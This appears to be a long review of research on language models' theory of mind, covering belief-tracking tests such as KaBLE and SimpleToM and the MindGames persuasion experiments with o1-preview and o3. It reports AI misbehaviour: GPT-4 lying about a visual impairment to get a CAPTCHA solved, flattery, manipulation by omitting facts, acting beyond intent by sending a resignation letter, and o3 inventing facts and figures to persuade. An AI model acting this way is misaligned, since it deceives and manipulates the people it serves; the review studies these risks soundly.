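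The other models improved in the inspection game when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 then did as well as people. Thinking about the employer may have helped it, since it predicted his choices better than chance. Gemini's average payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. Across people and models, those who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so Gemini may have earned more because its own choices became harder to predict.

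## Whether a model keeps track of what its user believes

Chatbot users, like the story characters and game opponents discussed so far, have beliefs, some of them false, and a good reply often depends on what those beliefs are. Models have trouble both when a user states a belief outright and when the model has to infer it from what the user asks for.

### "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"

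*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tests how models handle stated beliefs. Its question set, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks the model must judge whether a claim is true, in others whether somebody believes it, and in others what one person knows about another's knowledge. The 24 models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* (2025).

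In the first-person task, the user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. The model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable". The task uses 1,000 claims, half true and half false, and the right answer is always "Yes".

One of the false claims is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. In a later experiment with the same claims, the user told the model Gemma 3 12B that she supposed this was true, then asked whether she supposed it. Gemma correctly explained that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered "No". The answer should have been "Yes", because she had asked about her own opinion, which she had just stated.

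The task requires no inference about anyone's mind. A program that always answered "Yes" would get full marks, so a high score is not evidence of theory of mind. The useful measure is the difference between a model's scores on true and false claims, because the truth of a claim has no bearing on whether the user believes it. The table shows averages from Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025), in which "newer" models are those released with GPT-4o in May 2024 or later.

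| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true claims | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when another person's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models are much better at recognizing false claims, and they acknowledge Mary's false beliefs almost as reliably as her true ones. They have improved little at acknowledging the user's false beliefs. This is hard to explain as an inability to represent beliefs that differ from the facts, since the models would then fail with Mary too.

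### What a good answer contains

In an interview for Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the study's leaders, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. Zou says ChatGPT will explain that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

A good answer would acknowledge that the user holds the belief and tell him it is false. The table shows four possible replies.

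| Reply | Acknowledges the belief | Corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| You believe we use 10%, but that is a myth. | yes | yes |
| You believe we use 10%. | yes | no |
| It is a myth that we use only 10%. | no | yes |
| That's right, we use only 10%. | no | no |

KaBLE's first-person task doesn't distinguish between the first two replies, because it only checks whether the model acknowledges the belief. A model could therefore improve its score by no longer correcting people.

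Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, recommends that a model first register the user's state of mind and then check the fact. The order matters most when the belief itself is important, as when a patient tells a doctor that he stopped taking his tablets because he thinks they are poisoned. The doctor needs to know about that belief, and explaining the ingredients to the patient does not record it.

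### Can't represent the belief, or won't stop correcting it?

Developers train models to be accurate, and correcting a user's mistake is usually helpful. The failures on KaBLE might therefore come from a habit of correcting errors rather than an inability to represent the user's belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, using ten open-weight models and the 1,000 claims from the first-person task.

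They first replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The models acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones, by an average of 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". The last figure may exaggerate the problem, because "remember" in ordinary English implies that the thing happened, so "No" is arguably a correct answer when the belief is false.

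With "I seriously doubt", the difference reversed. The models acknowledged the user's doubt 69.1% of the time when the claim was false, but only 54.4% when it was true. Doubting a true claim is a mistake, like believing a false one. So the models were more likely to deny an attitude when it was mistaken, as one would expect if they were judging whether the user was right instead of reporting what the user thought.

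Nguyen and Salim then had another language model classify 9,000 of the explanations that the models wrote before answering. In about 43% of them, the model checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they checked it and 75.8% of the time if they did not. This does not show that checking caused the errors, since an obviously false claim might make a model more likely both to check it and to answer wrongly.

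A further experiment varied the checking directly. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that required the model to check facts, permitted it or told it that this was not its job. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", average accuracy was

- 48.3% with no added sentence
- 37.2% when the model had to check facts
- 56.8% when it was allowed to
- 80.7% when told that this was not its job

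All three sentences also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief, so that reminder alone can't explain why accuracy more than doubled from the version that required checking to the one that ruled it out.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives some of the scores for "I believe".

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to check facts |
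|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Qwen 3.5 is from 2026 and Gemma 3 from 2025, so the problem doesn't simply disappear as models get newer. One sentence raises Qwen's score from 33% to 96%, but it could hardly have taught the model to represent beliefs.

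The sentence might instead have made the models more likely to say "Yes", which is always the right answer in this task. Moving "Yes" to other positions in the list of options did not remove the improvement, but this rules out only a preference for the first option. In another experiment, Nguyen and Salim reduced the influence of the claim's words on Llama 3.1 8B while it was writing its answer. The model then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%, while its accuracy when asked whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. A general tendency to say "Yes" would have lowered the second score much more. In the other nine models, though, the same change had little effect or made the results slightly worse.

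The objection is therefore largely right about these models. Most of them can report a user's false belief, but they fail the task because they answer a different question. Zou's conclusion that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user may still be true, but the first-person task is weak evidence for it. Fact-checking would also help explain why reasoning models had difficulty, which surprised Zou, because long reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check facts.

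Nguyen and Salim did not vary how the models were trained, so we don't know whether training to correct errors produced the habit. They tested no closed models. They also tested only single questions, so their instruction might lose its effect in a long conversation. An assistant that has been told not to check facts may also stop correcting mistakes that matter. For example, a user with a false belief about her medication needs an assistant that recognizes what she believes and corrects it.

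### From knowing what someone thinks to using it

People seldom state their beliefs as KaBLE's users do, so an assistant usually has to infer them and then take them into account without being asked. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these two steps separately by asking three questions about the same two-sentence story. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

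- *Mental state:* is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- *Behaviour:* will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- *Judgement:* Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will pay for the chips, and it is reasonable for her to do so. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks, so the model has to know that the can isn't transparent. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, in settings such as shops, hospitals and offices, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators found valid.

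The table shows some of the scores, including those of later models that Gu and colleagues added in an updated version. Guessing would get 50% on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
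| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Almost every model in the table correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet many predict that she will report it, and most call her unreasonable for paying. GPT-4o, Llama and Claude score too far below 50% on judgement to be guessing. They seem to answer as if Mary knew what the reader knows. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

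Progress has been uneven. GPT-5 does worse than the older o1-preview on both behaviour and judgement. Models released since GPT-5 are considerably stronger in general, but this record gives little reason to assume they have closed the gap.

High scores on the first question are weak evidence that a model tracks what the character knows. The main character in every story is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% and the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%, though the smaller model is unlikely to understand people better. Adding stories in which Mary does know about the mould, like the true-belief stories in Kosinski's revised test, would have revealed a bias towards answering "no".

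### How far reminders help

Gu and colleagues tried three ways of helping the model: telling it to consider everyone's mental state, asking it to think step by step, and reminding it of its own answer to the first question. Telling it to consider mental states made little difference. The table shows how the other two changed the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question | No help | Step by step | Reminder |
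|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Behaviour | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | Judgement | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Behaviour | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Judgement | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Behaviour | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judgement | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

One of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers shows why longer reasoning may not be enough. In the scenario, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and alert animal control, because offering to help would put him at risk of a bite. Its reasoning did not address whether he knew about the snake.

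The reminder was more effective, although it only repeated the models' earlier output, so the models evidently had the information and were not using it. But the reminder is also a hint that Mary's ignorance is relevant. Working that out is a large part of the task, and nobody gives an assistant this hint in a normal conversation.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three small open-weight models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief training on an answered question from the same scenario raised it to 69.7%. When the researchers put the answered question in the prompt instead, the model scored 66.0% on behaviour, but its score on judgement fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had helped the model take Mary's perspective, both scores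 should have risen. The researchers conclude that ordinary testing understates what models can do, but that improvement with help does not prove a model had the necessary knowledge from the start.

Their scores also show how much results depend on the details of a test. They measured Llama 3.1 8B without help at 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2% on the three questions, where Gu and colleagues had found 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%, so small differences between models in such tables mean little. The general pattern, that models track mental states but fail to act on them, is more secure because *DialToM* (2026) cites the same result from another test, RecToM.

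### What this means for an assistant

SimpleToM tests models with questions about strangers in supermarkets, but an assistant could make the same mistake with its user. Suppose a user asks for directions to a pharmacy, and the assistant has just read that the pharmacy is closed today. If someone asked whether she knows it is closed, the assistant would probably answer that she doesn't. To be useful, it has to notice her mistake without being asked and tell her before she sets out.

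In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) describes the possible benefits and risks of assistants that infer what people think and want. She relies on arguments and examples rather than measurements, and calls for research into whether models already adapt their answers to users' mental states.

One benefit is that users would not have to spell out their goals. Someone who asks for help with filing a tax return may want an adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how filing works. An assistant that infers which one she wants doesn't have to ask her. But the inference can be wrong, and Street worries about assistants that can act on it. For example, an assistant might send a letter of resignation for a user who complains about his boss, when he wanted help asking for clarification about a project.

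Whether an assistant should act or ask depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure what the user wants, and annoying him with a clarifying question counts as 1 point of harm. If showing him the wrong tax guide does 5 points of harm, the expected harm of acting without asking is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points, so the assistant should go ahead. If an unwanted resignation does 1,000 points of harm, the expected harm is 50 points, so it should ask. This only works if the 95% is accurate, and the assistant has to estimate it from the user's words alone, without his face or tone of voice.

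An assistant could also help students a great deal by fitting its explanations to the user, leaving out what she already knows and simplifying what she would not follow. But people who ask the same question could then get answers of different quality. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less knowledgeable, who are also the least likely to notice. Zou raises a related worry that a model may rely on stereotypes when it infers what its user is like.

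Flattery depends on the same information. A model that can predict how a user will react to an answer can choose one that he will like. Street's example is a voter who wants the best candidate for his community but prefers answers that don't challenge his political biases. Training on human ratings may encourage a model to give him what he prefers at the moment rather than what he wants in the long run. On KaBLE, the models made the opposite mistake, contradicting a user who had only asked what he himself believed. A model may do both, correcting people about the Crusades, where the facts are easy to check, and agreeing with them about politics.

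Understanding users may also make a model seem more caring. Street expects this to be useful in teaching or psychological support, but thinks it could lead people to disclose too much or rely on the model emotionally. A user who thinks the model has noticed she is sad is already treating it as something with a mind.

The most serious risk Street discusses is manipulation. Foreseeing what people will believe makes it easier to deceive them deliberately. She describes a case in which GPT-4 told a person it had a visual impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Companies or political campaigns could use the same ability to make people want a product or vote a certain way. Street and her co-authors repeat the warning in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. The MindGames experiments test whether models can persuade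 people in this way.

An assistant can manipulate a user without saying anything false. If it can predict which facts would change her mind, it can leave them out, and its reply may look just like one that omits them because she already knows them.

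## Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden: the MindGames experiments

An assistant that tries to change a user's mind by leaving out facts has to work out which facts would change it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, 2025) turned this problem into a game called MindGames, in which one player tries to get another to choose a particular policy by deciding what to tell them. They build on Ho and colleagues' argument that changing what someone does in a new situation requires a causal model of that person's mind. They call the ability to use such a model to influence others "planning theory of mind".

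A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives an everyday example. Someone who wants a friend to go vegan can first find out whether he cares about animals, the environment or the time he spends cooking, then choose an argument to match. Other researchers had already shown that language models can change people's views on policies and conspiracy theories, and some found the models more persuasive than people. But a model in an open-ended conversation may succeed with arguments that work on most people, a possibility MindGames is meant to rule out.

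### The rules

Each game has a cover story, such as a debate about AI policy, ocean energy or meat in school lunches, and three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things. In the story about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the other player, the target, initially knows only five. The persuader has eight messages of at most 300 characters each to win the target over to one particular proposal. People who succeeded earned an extra dollar.

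The target is a simple bot. The researchers set whether it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and it picks the proposal that scores best given what it knows. GPT-4o reads each of the persuader's messages and records whether it states an effect or asks what the bot knows or likes. The bot then gives a scripted reply. It accepts every stated effect as true, regardless of how charming or eloquent the message is. It answers questions truthfully but reveals nothing unless asked.

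In the REVEALED condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and likes. In the HIDDEN condition, the screen leaves this information out, so the persuader has to ask the target for it.

An invented game shows why the choice of facts matters. Suppose the target values safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal 1 point for each of these the proposal would raise and subtracts 1 for each it would lower. The target counts unknown effects as zero and keeps its initial choice if there is a tie.

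| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score on what the target knows | Score on all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | raises (unknown) | no effect | 0 | 1 |
| B | no effect | raises (unknown) | raises (unknown) | 0 | 2 |
| C | lowers (unknown) | no effect | raises | 1 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants it to choose A.

| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | The target chooses |
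|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because of the tie |
| C lowers safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, because of the tie |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Moore and colleagues used a program to generate games with this structure, so that a persuader can't win by praising their own proposal or by telling the target everything. In REVEALED, the persuader can win with one well-chosen message. In HIDDEN, they need two, one to ask what the target likes and knows and another to state the two facts.

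### How often a persuader would win by luck

A persuader who talks at random will sometimes say the right things. Of the nine effects, two have to come up, two must not, and five make no difference. If the persuader states *n* effects at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither of the two harmful effects, and the bracket is the chance that both useful ones then come up. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six effects. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% as the baseline for their tests with the bot.

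A simple rule can do much better than random talk, though. In the invented game, a persuader could reveal everything about A and one other proposal, and nothing about the third. This wins if the other proposal is C and loses if it is B, so a persuader who chose between them by coin toss would win half the time without asking any questions. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its baseline does not exclude simple rules. Beating 10% in HIDDEN is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it might seem.

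### People and o1-preview

In the 2025 study, 124 people played 202 games in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED. They won 29% of the HIDDEN games and 22% of the REVEALED ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of its REVEALED games. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, won about 70%, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less.

In HIDDEN, o1-preview did not score significantly above the 10% baseline (p = 0.133), but the paper's statements imply three different scores for it: 18% (11 percentage points below people), 10% (68 points below its own score in REVEALED), and 20% (from a comparison with other versions of the game). The 18% figure best fits the reported statistical comparison with people, and would mean that o1-preview won about 36 of 200 games, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Moore and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between the five cover stories,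 which makes such a gap harder to establish. Still, saying that o1-preview did no better than chance would be too strong. On their project page, *Mind Games*, the researchers say it did "decently well" in HIDDEN although it very rarely asked about the target's mind.

In their first message in HIDDEN, people stated an average of 0.5 effects, while o1-preview stated 2.3. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, compared with 0% to 23% for the models. No people had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight. In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, o1-preview revealed so much that the target settled on the wrong proposal for good. This almost never happened when the model could see the target's knowledge and values.

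### o3 against the same bot

In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and compared it with the people from the earlier study. The model won 65% of games in REVEALED and 6% in HIDDEN.

People and o3 got their HIDDEN scores in different ways, as the formula for random talk shows. o3 stated 5.3 effects per game on average, and a persuader who stated five at random would win 7.4% of the time, so o3's choice of effects was no better than random. People stated 2.5 effects on average. Stating two effects at random would win 2.5% of games and stating three would win 4.9%, but people won 29%, so at least some of them must have chosen carefully.

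One published HIDDEN game shows what went wrong. o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust. It repeated this case in its next two messages, and only then asked how the bot felt about speed and trust. The bot disliked both. o3 then revealed that A lowers safety, which counted in A's favor because the bot disliked safety too. It claimed that this effect was about three times as large as the others, added up the scores, and concluded that A was the best choice. The arithmetic was correct, but o3 had made up the sizes, and the bot did not switch.

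In another HIDDEN game, about education policy, a person began by asking the bot which proposal it preferred and what it liked, and learned that it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The person mistakenly mentioned that proposal A raises achievement, but then pointed out that C raises competitiveness and A lowers it, and the bot switched to A. Learning what the bot disliked was enough to persuade it, and the person never asked what it knew.

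### People in place of the bot

The bot is unlike anyone a persuader would normally meet, so Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments with human targets. In the first, 152 people served as persuaders or targets. The researchers assigned each target a set of values, for example to like safety, dislike speed and be indifferent to trust, and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the second, with 79 people, targets had no assigned role and first answered a survey about their real views, such as whether they would prefer language model development to speed up or slow down. In the REVEALED condition, the persuader could see some of their answers. Participants did not know until afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to o3.

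The table shows how often persuaders succeeded, with the number of games in brackets for the two new experiments.

| Target | Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own views | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
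| People with their own views | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as people did in every condition. In both experiments, its lead was statistically significant in the REVEALED condition but not in the HIDDEN condition.

These scores come from small samples. The researchers had planned for 200 games in each condition but lowered this to 100 when too many participants dropped out. They also discarded every game in which the target's choice before the conversation was not the best one by the target's own values, which removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the role-play experiment and 224 of 370 in the other. The 94% score means that o3 won 17 of 18 games, and a rough 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 74% to 99%. For the 43% score, or 10 of 23 games, the interval runs from 26% to 63%.

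In the experiment with people's real views, the exclusions also removed a larger share of the games with o3 as persuader (about three quarters) than of those with human persuaders (about half). The persuader can't have caused this difference, since targets made their first choice before receiving any messages. Each person could play up to five games, so a few unusual participants may have had a large effect.

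When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 kept its advantage over people in REVEALED. With people's real views, o3 was then also significantly ahead in HIDDEN, even after a correction for testing several hypotheses. But the gap between o3's scores in the two conditions, 43% and 94%, was no longer significant. The finding that o3 persuades people well is therefore better supported than the finding that it benefits from seeing their views.

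One published conversation that the paper attributes to a human persuader has long, polished messages that read much more like o3's than like those of the other participants. The conversation may be mislabeled, or the participant may have used a chatbot.

### Persuasion without a model of the listener

To find out how o3 persuaded people, Moore and colleagues counted how many questions each persuader asked about the target's knowledge or values, and how many effects it stated. The table gives averages per game.

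| Target | Persuader | Questions, HIDDEN | Questions, REVEALED | Effects stated, HIDDEN | Effects stated, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Bot | o3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| People playing a role | People | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| People with their own views | People | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
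| People with their own views | o3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

With targets who played a role, o3 succeeded in 51% of its HIDDEN games, even though it asked a question in fewer than half of them. It could hardly have been following the strategy needed to persuade the bot.

The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen given the information each human target received. In the role-play experiment, it would have accepted the persuader's proposal in only 2% of HIDDEN games, whether the persuader was a person or o3. So people, like o3, persuaded human targets mostly by means other than choosing the right facts. This fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion that people influence one another largely out of habit and plan only when they have to.

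Some of the difference arises because people volunteer what they want. A target might ask which option is best for the environment, for example, and the persuader then learns about her values without having to ask. A HIDDEN game with such a target is close to a REVEALED one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used that information to choose the right facts would have convinced the bot as well.

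People may also agree to a proposal when they lose nothing by it. In the invented game, a target who has learned only that A raises speed rates A and C equally. The bot will stay with C, but a person who knows that the persuader wants A might choose A. She would be better off, because C has a drawback she doesn't know about. Counting all the facts, C is worth 0 to her and A is worth 1. The role-play games contain many such cases. Human targets made the same choice as the bot would have 61% of the time and a different but equally good choice 20% of the time. Judged on all the facts, their choice was better than the bot's 19% of the time and almost never worse. So o3's success with these targets did not depend on tricking them into choices that went against their assigned values.

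Persuaders can also try to change what the target cares about. When a target in a conversation about school lunches praised proposal A for offering more choice, o3 replied that a wider choice of meals leads to longer queues and more waste. This argument would have had no effect on the bot, because queues are not among the three things it is programmed to value.

Some of o3's arguments relied on invented facts. When one target asked how a proposal for ocean energy would help marine life, o3 described slow, shielded turbines and frames that act as artificial reefs, and said that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game's materials specify only whether each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect the health of marine ecosystems. The published conversations contain several such inventions, but they don't show how often o3 invented facts overall. An answer like this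 can persuade a target even if the persuader knows nothing about her beliefs beyond what she asked.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded partly by giving a lot of information, having learned that long answers tend to earn rewards. Their supplementary analysis gives this little support. In the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for the type of persuader and the number of effects stated, and the number of effects made no detectable difference. Because o3 wrote about 250 characters per message and people about 85, the effect of length is hard to separate from other differences between them, but something other than volume probably made o3's messages convincing.

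### Does o3 lack planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies. They base the claim about o3 mainly on its 6% success rate against the bot in HIDDEN. o3's success with people isn't evidence against this claim, since human persuaders also managed without planning there. They acknowledge that the 6% rate could have other causes, including limits on memory or multi-step planning and a poor fit between o3 and an unhelpful partner.

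The instructions to the players weaken the case further. They state that the target will choose whichever proposal maximizes its likes and minimizes its dislikes, given what it knows, and that it may be unaware of some effects. So every persuader is told how the target's beliefs and desires produce its choice, which is the causal model the game is supposed to test for. HIDDEN withholds only the particular beliefs and desires to put into that model. The difference between the two conditions therefore shows how well a persuader gathers and uses this information, and is weaker evidence of whether the persuader understands that beliefs and desires cause choices.

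For the same reason, a high score in REVEALED shows that o3 can use a model of the target's mind once it has one, not that it would have understood the target without the explanation. To win, o3 had to foresee how different facts would change the target's choice, and it did this three times as often as people.

#### Hints and examples

With o1-preview, the 2025 study tried four changes to the HIDDEN condition, in 20 games each:

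- The model deals with an automated system that approves experiments using rare metals, and the instructions avoid words such as "think" and "believe".
- A hint says that the model might ask what the target likes and knows.
- The prompt includes a complete game in which the persuader asks first and then states only the necessary facts.
- The model chooses from a list of permitted moves, such as asking about values or stating an effect, and cannot write freely.

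The success rate of o1-preview rose from 20% to 60% with the complete game as an example, and to 80% with the list of moves, about the same as in REVEALED. DeepSeek R1 improved only with the list. The models without reasoning training asked more questions but did not improve. The hint led o1-preview to ask more questions too, but Moore and colleagues say that prompting models to ask did not improve their performance.

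These results suggest that o1-preview could do every step of the task and that its main problem was organizing the steps in free conversation. A model that lacked the concept of a hidden preference would be unlikely to win 16 games out of 20 just because it was given a list of possible moves. But the list also reminds the model that it can ask questions, prevents it from giving away facts in passing, and removes the need for GPT-4o to interpret its messages, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is itself part of theory of mind, since people do it without a list. This is a fair point about what assistants can be trusted to do unprompted, but it is a different claim from saying that a model has no causal understanding of minds.

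The people also had an advantage because they played 3.2 games on average, so they could learn in the first that the bot answers only what it is asked. Some participants never won, while others began to win after their first game. The models saw no previous games, but o1-preview's score tripled when it was shown an example of a successful one.

The version about metals helps test whether the weakness is specific to reasoning about minds. Moore and colleagues mention no improvement in o1-preview's success there. If a model fails just as often when it has to find out what an approval system favours, it may have trouble gathering information of any kind before acting. Twenty games are too few to be sure, and the approval system still had preferences and gaps in its information, though they were called something else.

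#### The bot and its reader

The bot's unusual behavior may have hurt o3's performance. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people offer relevant information without being asked, and the bot never does. When o3 got a stock reply, it tended to argue harder. People did better with the same bot, so its behavior can't fully explain o3's failure, but it does limit what the failure shows about how o3 would do in conversations with people.

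GPT-4o sometimes misread the messages. Compared with a human reader on 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that stated an effect and 3 of the 17 that asked a question. If every statement has the same chance of being registered, a persuader who states each of the two right facts once, in separate messages, will get both across only about 58% of the time. An attentive persuader can notice a missed statement, because the bot repeats what it has registered, and can then try again. But GPT-4o also read the messages in REVEALED, where o3 won 65% of games, so these errors are unlikely to explain why o3 did so much worse in HIDDEN.

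#### Why people did so badly in REVEALED

In the REVEALED condition, the screen showed people everything the target knew and liked, and they could win with one message. They won only 22% of these games, so they must have had some difficulty other than finding out what the target thought. The 2026 paper treats similar scores in both conditions as a sign of planning theory of mind, because someone who can find out what the target thinks gains little from being shown it, but that reasoning would make sense only if people had won most of the games.

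Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. Players also had to keep up to seventeen pieces of information in mind (the nine effects, the five the target knew, and its three preferences). In REVEALED, people kept asking the bot about its knowledge and values even though the answers were on the screen, so some may not have noticed the panel or understood what it was for. The researchers also reran the REVEALED condition later because of an error, so the two groups were recruited at different times. The 7-point difference between the conditions was not significant (p = 0.071) and may be due to chance.

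The low score makes the comparison with o3 harder to interpret. Some people can clearly do what HIDDEN requires, since a few won every game they played. Many others failed even the easier version, but we wouldn't conclude that they have no causal understanding of other people. We should be just as cautious about a model that fails only the harder version.

The HIDDEN result shows only that, in a free conversation with a partner who volunteers nothing, o3 starts arguing before it knows what the partner wants, and its questions come too late or do not guide what it says next. The 2026 paper doesn't test o3 with an example or a list of moves, which helped o1-preview, so we don't know whether they would help o3 too. It also tests no newer model, so its results don't show whether the much stronger systems released since April 2025 would ask first. In work by other researchers, *Theory of Mind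 Beyond Conversational Persuasion* tests whether models can give others particular beliefs through actions instead of conversation.

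## Tests in which a model must act on what others know

MindGames tests whether a model can find out what someone thinks and use it to persuade them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that most theory of mind tests for language models cannot show how a model adapts to a new partner. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner during an interaction by responding rationally to how that partner behaves.

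Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock. After a few rounds, it may correctly predict "rock" when asked for the opponent's next move. But if it still plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, it will win only a third of the rounds. If it used its prediction, it would play paper and win almost every time.

Riemer and colleagues tested open-source models with partners who followed very simple rules like this one. Many of the models predicted their partners' behavior well but had trouble adapting to it. The researchers attribute the usual tests to a habit of treating models like people. A test for people can stop at the prediction because we can usually assume that a person who expects rock will play paper.

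They add that a model can adapt well without predicting well. A player who repeats whatever won last time will soon be playing paper in every round without having thought about the opponent. Ho and colleagues would call this a habit, so adapting well is not by itself evidence of a causal model of someone's mind. A good test needs to vary the goals enough that habits don't succeed.

### Producing a belief instead of reporting one

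*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from an earlier one, ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024). ExploreToM is a program that writes stories by choosing random actions one after another. After each action, it updates a record of where everything is and what each character believes. In one story, Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, then leaves and texts Charles about it. The record then shows that Anne knows about the salt because she saw it, and that Charles knows because Beth told him. The program can therefore generate the question "Does Anne know that the apple is salted?" and grade the answer automatically.

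Slater and colleagues' version, NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for "non-conversational planning"), runs this process in reverse. The model receives a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with and has to bring them about. It can send people from room to room, move objects, put them in containers or take them out, and change settings such as the temperature of a minibar, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. The characters go where the model sends them and otherwise only watch. Anyone in a room sees everything that happens there, and anyone who comes back sees the room's current state, except for what is inside closed containers.

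One goal is for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The player can achieve this in three steps, not counting their own walking between rooms.

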